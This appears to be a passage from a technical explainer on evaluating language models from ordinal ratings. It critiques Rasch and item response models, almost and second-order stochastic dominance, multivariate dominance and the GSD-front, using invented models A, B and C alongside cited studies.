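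One of the study's comparisons between AI judges and people shows how the assumed distribution of quality can affect a result. For each, it takes the typical latent quality of outputs with the highest rating and subtracts that of outputs with the lowest. It then divides the AI judge's difference by people's. Choi and colleagues interpret the high ratios they found as a sign that AI judges perceive quality differences more broadly than people. But the model assumes that latent quality has a standard normal distribution for each judge, so using the ends of the scale less often also produces a larger difference. If people gave the highest and lowest ratings to 30% of outputs each and an AI judge gave them to 5% each, the ratio would be about 1.9 even if both ordered all the outputs identically.

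Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, looked at what the Rasch model leaves unexplained. Eight people and 17 small AI models had rated the same 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted one model to the people's ratings and another to the AI models' ratings. The correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three human experts and the seven largest AI models.

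They then measured how far the ratings were from the model's predictions, as a sign of which summaries were hard to judge. People and AI models had trouble with different summaries, and the correlation between them was only 0.15. The AI models had more trouble checking a summary's facts against the source, while people had more trouble judging its coherence. Replacing people with AI judges therefore changes which outputs get unpredictable ratings, even when the two groups roughly agree on quality.

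### The case for and against these models

The main argument for these models is practical. An evaluation may have 50 raters who each judged 20 outputs, with little overlap between raters. Analyzing each rater separately would establish nothing, and pooling the ratings would confuse the raters' severity with the quality of the AI models. A Rasch model can use all 1,000 ratings at once, identify unusual raters and produce a single ranking with margins of error. If severity is roughly additive, ignoring it wastes information and can put the wrong AI model first.

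The main argument against these models is that their single ranking can depend on the assumed curve. The equal-variance probit and logit both put C ahead of A, but a curve with a longer upper tail, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), puts A ahead. All three fit the ratings badly, so a careful analyst would reject them and allow unequal spreads. That fixes the fit, but a mild change of scale still reverses the order of the means. All three curves put A ahead of B, because A has ordinal dominance over B.

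Item response models can also be hard to estimate. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Traditional estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. The simulations concern test questions rather than human ratings, but a comparison of three or four models provides even less information about how abilities are distributed.

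### Reporting both analyses

An evaluator can publish the results that need no assumed shape next to those from the model, so that readers can see what the assumptions add. For the three invented models, with the shares treated as exact and the same cutpoints for all models, the report might look like this:

| Pair | No assumed shape | Equal-variance probit | Unequal-variance probit |
|---|---|---|---|
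| A and B | A is better at 31% of quantiles, B at none for certain | A is better throughout; good fit | A has the higher mean; the curves cross only in the extreme upper tail |
| A and C | A is better at 13%, C at 17% | C is better throughout; poor fit | C has the higher mean; the curves cross at the 0.34 quantile |
| B and C | B is better at 2%, C at 37% | C is better throughout; poor fit | C has the higher mean; the curves cross at the 0.17 quantile |

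The first column supports a limited claim about A and B. The model, which assumes a normal curve, extends that claim to nearly the whole distribution, and readers who find the assumption plausible can accept the extension. For A and C, the report should say that neither is better throughout the distribution and that the order of their means depends on the scale.

With several raters, the report should also state how many outputs each pair of raters both rated, and give the ranking before and after the severity adjustment. If the two rankings differ, the evaluator should check which raters judged which model's outputs, as in the example where the strict rater judged most of A's. If each rater's work was split evenly between the models and the ranking still changes, severity is an unlikely explanation, and the evaluator should suspect the rating model's scale or its assumed shape.

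## Dominance tests already applied to language models

Researchers have already tested language models for stochastic dominance, but these tests compare recorded scores, not the quality behind them. Applied to five-point ratings, such a test can establish ordinal dominance, but latent dominance also depends on differences in quality within each category. Unlike the tests of ordinal dominance described earlier, the methods below tolerate small violations of dominance, take account of risk or combine several metrics.

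### Almost stochastic dominance

Exact dominance fails if two curves cross anywhere, even if one model is far ahead almost everywhere else. Leshno and Levy therefore proposed in 2002 to ignore small violations, and del Barrio and colleagues developed a version based on quantiles in 2018. To check whether A almost dominates C, their method calculates a *violation ratio*:

∫ (Q_C(τ) − Q_A(τ))₊² dτ / ∫ (Q_A(τ) − Q_C(τ))² dτ

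The plus sign means the numerator includes only the quantiles where C is ahead. The ratio is 0 if A dominates C and 1 if C dominates A, and the ratios for the two directions add up to 1. A almost dominates C if its ratio is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. Its null hypothesis is that the ratio exceeds the tolerance, so a significant result is evidence for near-dominance.

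Because the ratio squares the distances between scores, it has a problem on an ordinal scale that exact dominance doesn't have. The table shows the ratio for A and C. The last two rows use the normal curves fitted earlier, once as they are and once after Bond and Lang's left-skewing transformation with k = 0.5.

| Scale | A's violation ratio | C's violation ratio | Result at a tolerance of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
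| Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | Neither almost dominates |
| Scores of 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | A almost dominates C |
| Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | C almost dominates A |
| Latent quality, normal curves | 0.80 | 0.20 | C almost dominates A |
| Latent quality, skewed left | 0.06 | 0.94 | A almost dominates C |

All five rows are compatible with the same ratings. But A's ratio against B is 0 for any increasing set of scores, because A ordinally dominates B. The ratio therefore depends on how the categories are numbered unless it is 0 or 1.

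Choosing one tolerance that ranks many models consistently is hard, so Nitsure and colleagues also define *relative dominance*, which needs no tolerance. They average each model's violation ratios against all its rivals and rank the model with the lowest average first. The ranking still depends on the scores assigned to the ratings. With scores of 1 to 5, the averages are 0.24 for C, 0.28 for A and 0.97 for B, so C ranks first. With scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, A ranks first.

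### Second-order dominance and bad outputs

First-order dominance means that everyone who prefers higher scores will prefer the dominant model. *Second-order dominance* asks only for the agreement of people who are also averse to risk, meaning that each further improvement in the score matters no more to them than the last. A has it over B if

∫₀^τ Q_A(t) dt ≥ ∫₀^τ Q_B(t) dt for every τ

Dividing both sides by τ turns this into a comparison of the average score of each model's worst outputs, whether those are the worst 1%, the worst 20% or all of them. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies that the dominant model's overall average is at least as high as the other's.

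Nitsure and colleagues chose this criterion to get a ranking that accounts for rare failures. They compared 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic metrics. The mean win rate, the usual leaderboard measure, ranked Flan-T5 sixth, while all their other rankings put it close to last. The mean win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals but not how badly it fails when it loses.

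That advantage depends on a cardinal scale, which ratings lack. A doesn't have second-order dominance over C with scores of 1 to 5, because its average is 0.04 lower, but it does with scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. An evaluator could require second-order dominance under every increasing set of scores, but A's average would then have to be at least as high as C's under all of them, which is equivalent to ordinal dominance.

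A weaker assumption is that the steps between categories never get larger towards the top of the scale. With scores of 1 to 5, one model second-order dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every set of scores that meets this assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for someone who cares most about avoiding failures, but it can't be established from the ratings alone.

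It also ignores differences within categories. No relabelling of the categories can give C second-order dominance over A, because C has more ratings of 1. But if A's few responses rated 1 were far worse than C's, C could have second-order dominance in latent quality.

Nitsure and colleagues' method for combining metrics partly avoids the choice of scores. They replace each score with the share of all models' scores that are at or below it, then take a weighted geometric mean across metrics. For a single five-point rating, with equal numbers of ratings from A and C, this would give the categories scores of 0.07, 0.185, 0.39, 0.675 and 1. Numbering the categories differently would not change these scores. But the step up to each category equals the share of ratings in it, so the spacing depends on which models are in the pool. Adding several models that mostly get 2s would widen the step from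 1 to 2 and could put A ahead of C, even though neither model's ratings changed.

They checked their rankings against judgments by ChatGPT, which had compared the models' answers in pairs. It could prefer either answer or call them equally good or equally bad. Each win adds 2 to a model's score, each loss subtracts 2, and both kinds of tie count as 0. A model therefore gets the same score on a prompt where every answer is excellent as on one where every answer is terrible. Second-order dominance in such scores concerns the risk of losing to rivals, not the risk of giving a bad answer.

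The formulas for sampling error also assume that scores have a smooth distribution. The ChatGPT scores take only a limited number of values, but the analysis treats them as continuous. Ratings in five categories fit that assumption even less well.

In a separate comparison of the toxicity of five models' outputs, the first-order and second-order rankings were the same when toxic and harmless prompts were combined. But dominance in a program's scores can depend on the program's input. Falcon 40B moved from fourth place to second when the input included the prompt as well as the model's continuation.

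An evaluator can also be interested in dominance in the recorded scores themselves. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) compared the accuracy of GPT-4o and people on two tests of recognizing emotions. Comparing how many items each gets right requires no inference about a latent scale. On both tests, the study rejected the hypothesis that people dominate GPT-4o but did not reject the hypothesis that GPT-4o dominates people. It took the second result as confirmation that GPT-4o dominates, although failing to reject a hypothesis is only weak evidence for it. The study's interpretation of second-order dominance as a sign of greater stability is also a problem, because first-order dominance implies second-order dominance even when the dominant model's scores vary more.

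### Several metrics at once

Comparing models one metric at a time can hide how the metrics are related. Suppose half of one model's answers score 5 for both accuracy and style, and the other half score 1 for both. Half of a second model's answers score 5 for accuracy and 1 for style, and the other half score 1 for accuracy and 5 for style. The two models have the same distribution of scores on each metric, but only the first produces answers that are both accurate and well styled.

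*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of dominance that captures this. One model dominates another if we can pair up their outputs so that, in every pair, the first model's output is at least as good on every metric. Neither model in the example dominates the other, because one model has some answers that score 1 on both metrics, which are worse than all of the other model's answers, and some that score 5 on both, which are better than all of them.

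When no perfect pairing exists, Rioux and colleagues find the pairing with the smallest total shortfall and use it to calculate a violation ratio. If they estimate this directly, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of outputs and d the number of metrics. With nine metrics, halving the error could take 512 times as many outputs. They add a penalty that spreads each output over many partners, which makes the error shrink as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many outputs.

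They tested the method on the same 12 models using nine automatic metrics. Its ranking agreed more closely with the one based on ChatGPT's judgments than did the rankings from two methods that first merge the metrics into a single number. They suggest this is because the method accounts for how the metrics depend on each other.

The exact definition uses only the order of scores on each metric, so it would suit several ordinal ratings. The violation ratio also needs a unit for each metric, because it adds up shortfalls across metrics. It doesn't fall to 0 even when one model dominates, because the shortfall function used in the experiment never reaches 0. If one model always beat another by one unit on every metric, its ratio would be 0.43, not far below the 0.5 that two identical models would get. The ratio is therefore better for ranking models than for establishing that one dominates.

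### Generalized stochastic dominance

Evaluations often combine ratings, which only have an order, with automatic metrics whose differences researchers are willing to interpret. *Generalized stochastic dominance* (GSD) uses both kinds of information without assigning weights to the metrics. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) used it to compare classifiers. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) added a way to identify the systems that no other system dominates, and a test for whether a given system is one of them.

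Write x = (x_1, …, x_n) for the scores that one output gets on n metrics. The order relation puts x at or above y if

x_i ≥ y_i for every metric i

Another relation compares the sizes of improvements. An improvement from y to x counts for at least as much as one from y′ to x′ if

x_i − y_i ≥ x′_i − y′_i for every cardinal metric i, and

x_j ≥ x′_j ≥ y′_j ≥ y_j for every ordinal metric j

On a rating scale, going from 2 to 5 counts for at least as much as going from 3 to 4, because it includes that step. The relation doesn't compare going from 1 to 2 with going from 4 to 5, so it requires no assumption about the spacing of the categories.

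A utility function u turns all of an output's scores into one number. It is admissible if it respects both relations:

u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x is at or above y

u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(x′) − u(y′) whenever the first improvement counts for at least as much as the second

System S dominates system T if its average utility is at least as high for every admissible u:

E[u(S)] ≥ E[u(T)] for all u in U

Here U is the set of admissible functions. A system S strictly dominates a system T if S dominates T but T doesn't dominate S. The *GSD-front* is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates.

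GSD reduces to a simpler method in two special cases. If the only metric is an ordinal rating, U contains every function that never gives a better category a lower number, and GSD is the same as ordinal dominance. Of the three invented models, only B is dominated, so the GSD-front consists of A and C. If the only metric is cardinal and can take any value in a range, equal differences in the metric must correspond to equal differences in utility. The functions in U are then straight lines, and GSD compares averages.

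Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy and two measures of computing time. No classifier matched or beat another on every measure and every dataset, so comparing them dataset by dataset would have eliminated none. GSD, which compares whole distributions, left three on the front. Jansen and colleagues advise against using the method mainly to find the best system, because the front often contains several systems. They recommend it for checking whether a new system could improve on existing ones.

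### Human text against five decoding methods

Garces Arias and colleagues applied this test to generated text in 2025. They took 50 prompts, half from Wikipedia articles and half from news stories, and collected six continuations of each. A person wrote one, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small language model from 2024, produced the other five using different *decoding methods*, which are rules for choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. An automatic metric, Q\*Text, provided a cardinal score based on coherence, variety and how predictable the wording was.

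| Source of text | Q\*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

These are averages, which the test itself doesn't use for the ratings. It starts from the null hypothesis that human text is not on the front, meaning that at least one decoding method dominates it. There is a separate test for each method, and all five must reject. For method S and human text H, the statistic is the smallest value of

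E[u(S)] − E[u(H)]

over all admissible u. If it is not negative, S dominates H in the sample. A value far enough below 0 is evidence against domination. Garces Arias and colleagues print the statistic with H first, which would instead measure how close human text comes to dominating S. The hypothesis they state requires the order used by Jansen and colleagues, with the competing method first.

All five tests were significant at the 5% level, which supports the conclusion that no decoding method dominates human text. This is somewhat stronger than finding no evidence of domination, which is how the paper sometimes describes the result. But as Garces Arias and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that human text dominates any of the methods.

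A system can also reach the front through its score on the automatic metric Q\*Text alone. An admissible utility function can depend only on Q\*Text, so the system with the highest average Q\*Text in a sample can't be dominated in that sample. Human text had the highest average by more than 9 points, so the metric could have produced the result even if both raters had disliked the human text.

Treating Q\*Text as cardinal is questionable too. Garces Arias and colleagues explain that its nine parameters were chosen to maximize a rank correlation with human ratings. A rank correlation depends only on how the scores order the texts, so maximizing it gives no reason to think that a rise from 10 to 20 is as large an improvement as a rise from 40 to 50. Treating Q\*Text as ordinal would avoid that assumption but might make the test less sensitive. When Jansen and colleagues treated accuracy as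 ordinal in their comparison of classifiers, none of the differences remained significant.

The method doesn't assume equal steps between rating categories. That assumption would have been hard to defend, because the lowest two categories were labelled "very poor" and "fair", with no "poor" in between. Each rater also counts as a separate metric, so it doesn't matter that one was stricter. The two raters differed by 0.82 points on average, and the rank correlation between their ratings was 0.52. Such disagreement makes dominance harder to achieve, because a dominant system has to satisfy both raters.

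The result is also fragile because the test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population, although they came from two sources and the raters' standards may have changed as they worked. Garces Arias and colleagues therefore calculated how many of the 50 prompts could come from an arbitrary other distribution before significance was lost. One comparison stayed significant with up to three such prompts, but the other four did so with only one. The joint result requires all five to be significant, so it also allows only one.

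### Which conclusions carry over to latent quality

Relabelling the ratings doesn't change GSD's result, but GSD treats all outputs in a category as equal unless another metric separates them. Tolerating small violations or adding metrics doesn't solve this. So even if one system dominates another under GSD, it may not dominate in latent quality.

If each rater applies the same cutpoints to every text, a finding that no system dominates another on the ratings also holds for latent quality, apart from sampling error, as it does for ordinal dominance. Any utility function that is admissible for the ratings is then also admissible for latent quality, since it only merges some quality levels into one category. A decoding method that dominated human text in a version of GSD based on latent quality would therefore also dominate it on the ratings. The ratings in this study were blind, which makes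 equal cutpoints fairly plausible.

If the shares are exact and the cutpoints are equal, an evaluator who uses the GSD-front as a shortlist is justified in keeping every system on it, because no other candidate dominates any of them in latent quality. Dropping a system is riskier, because one that is dominated on the ratings, as B is, may still be better at some quantiles of latent quality.
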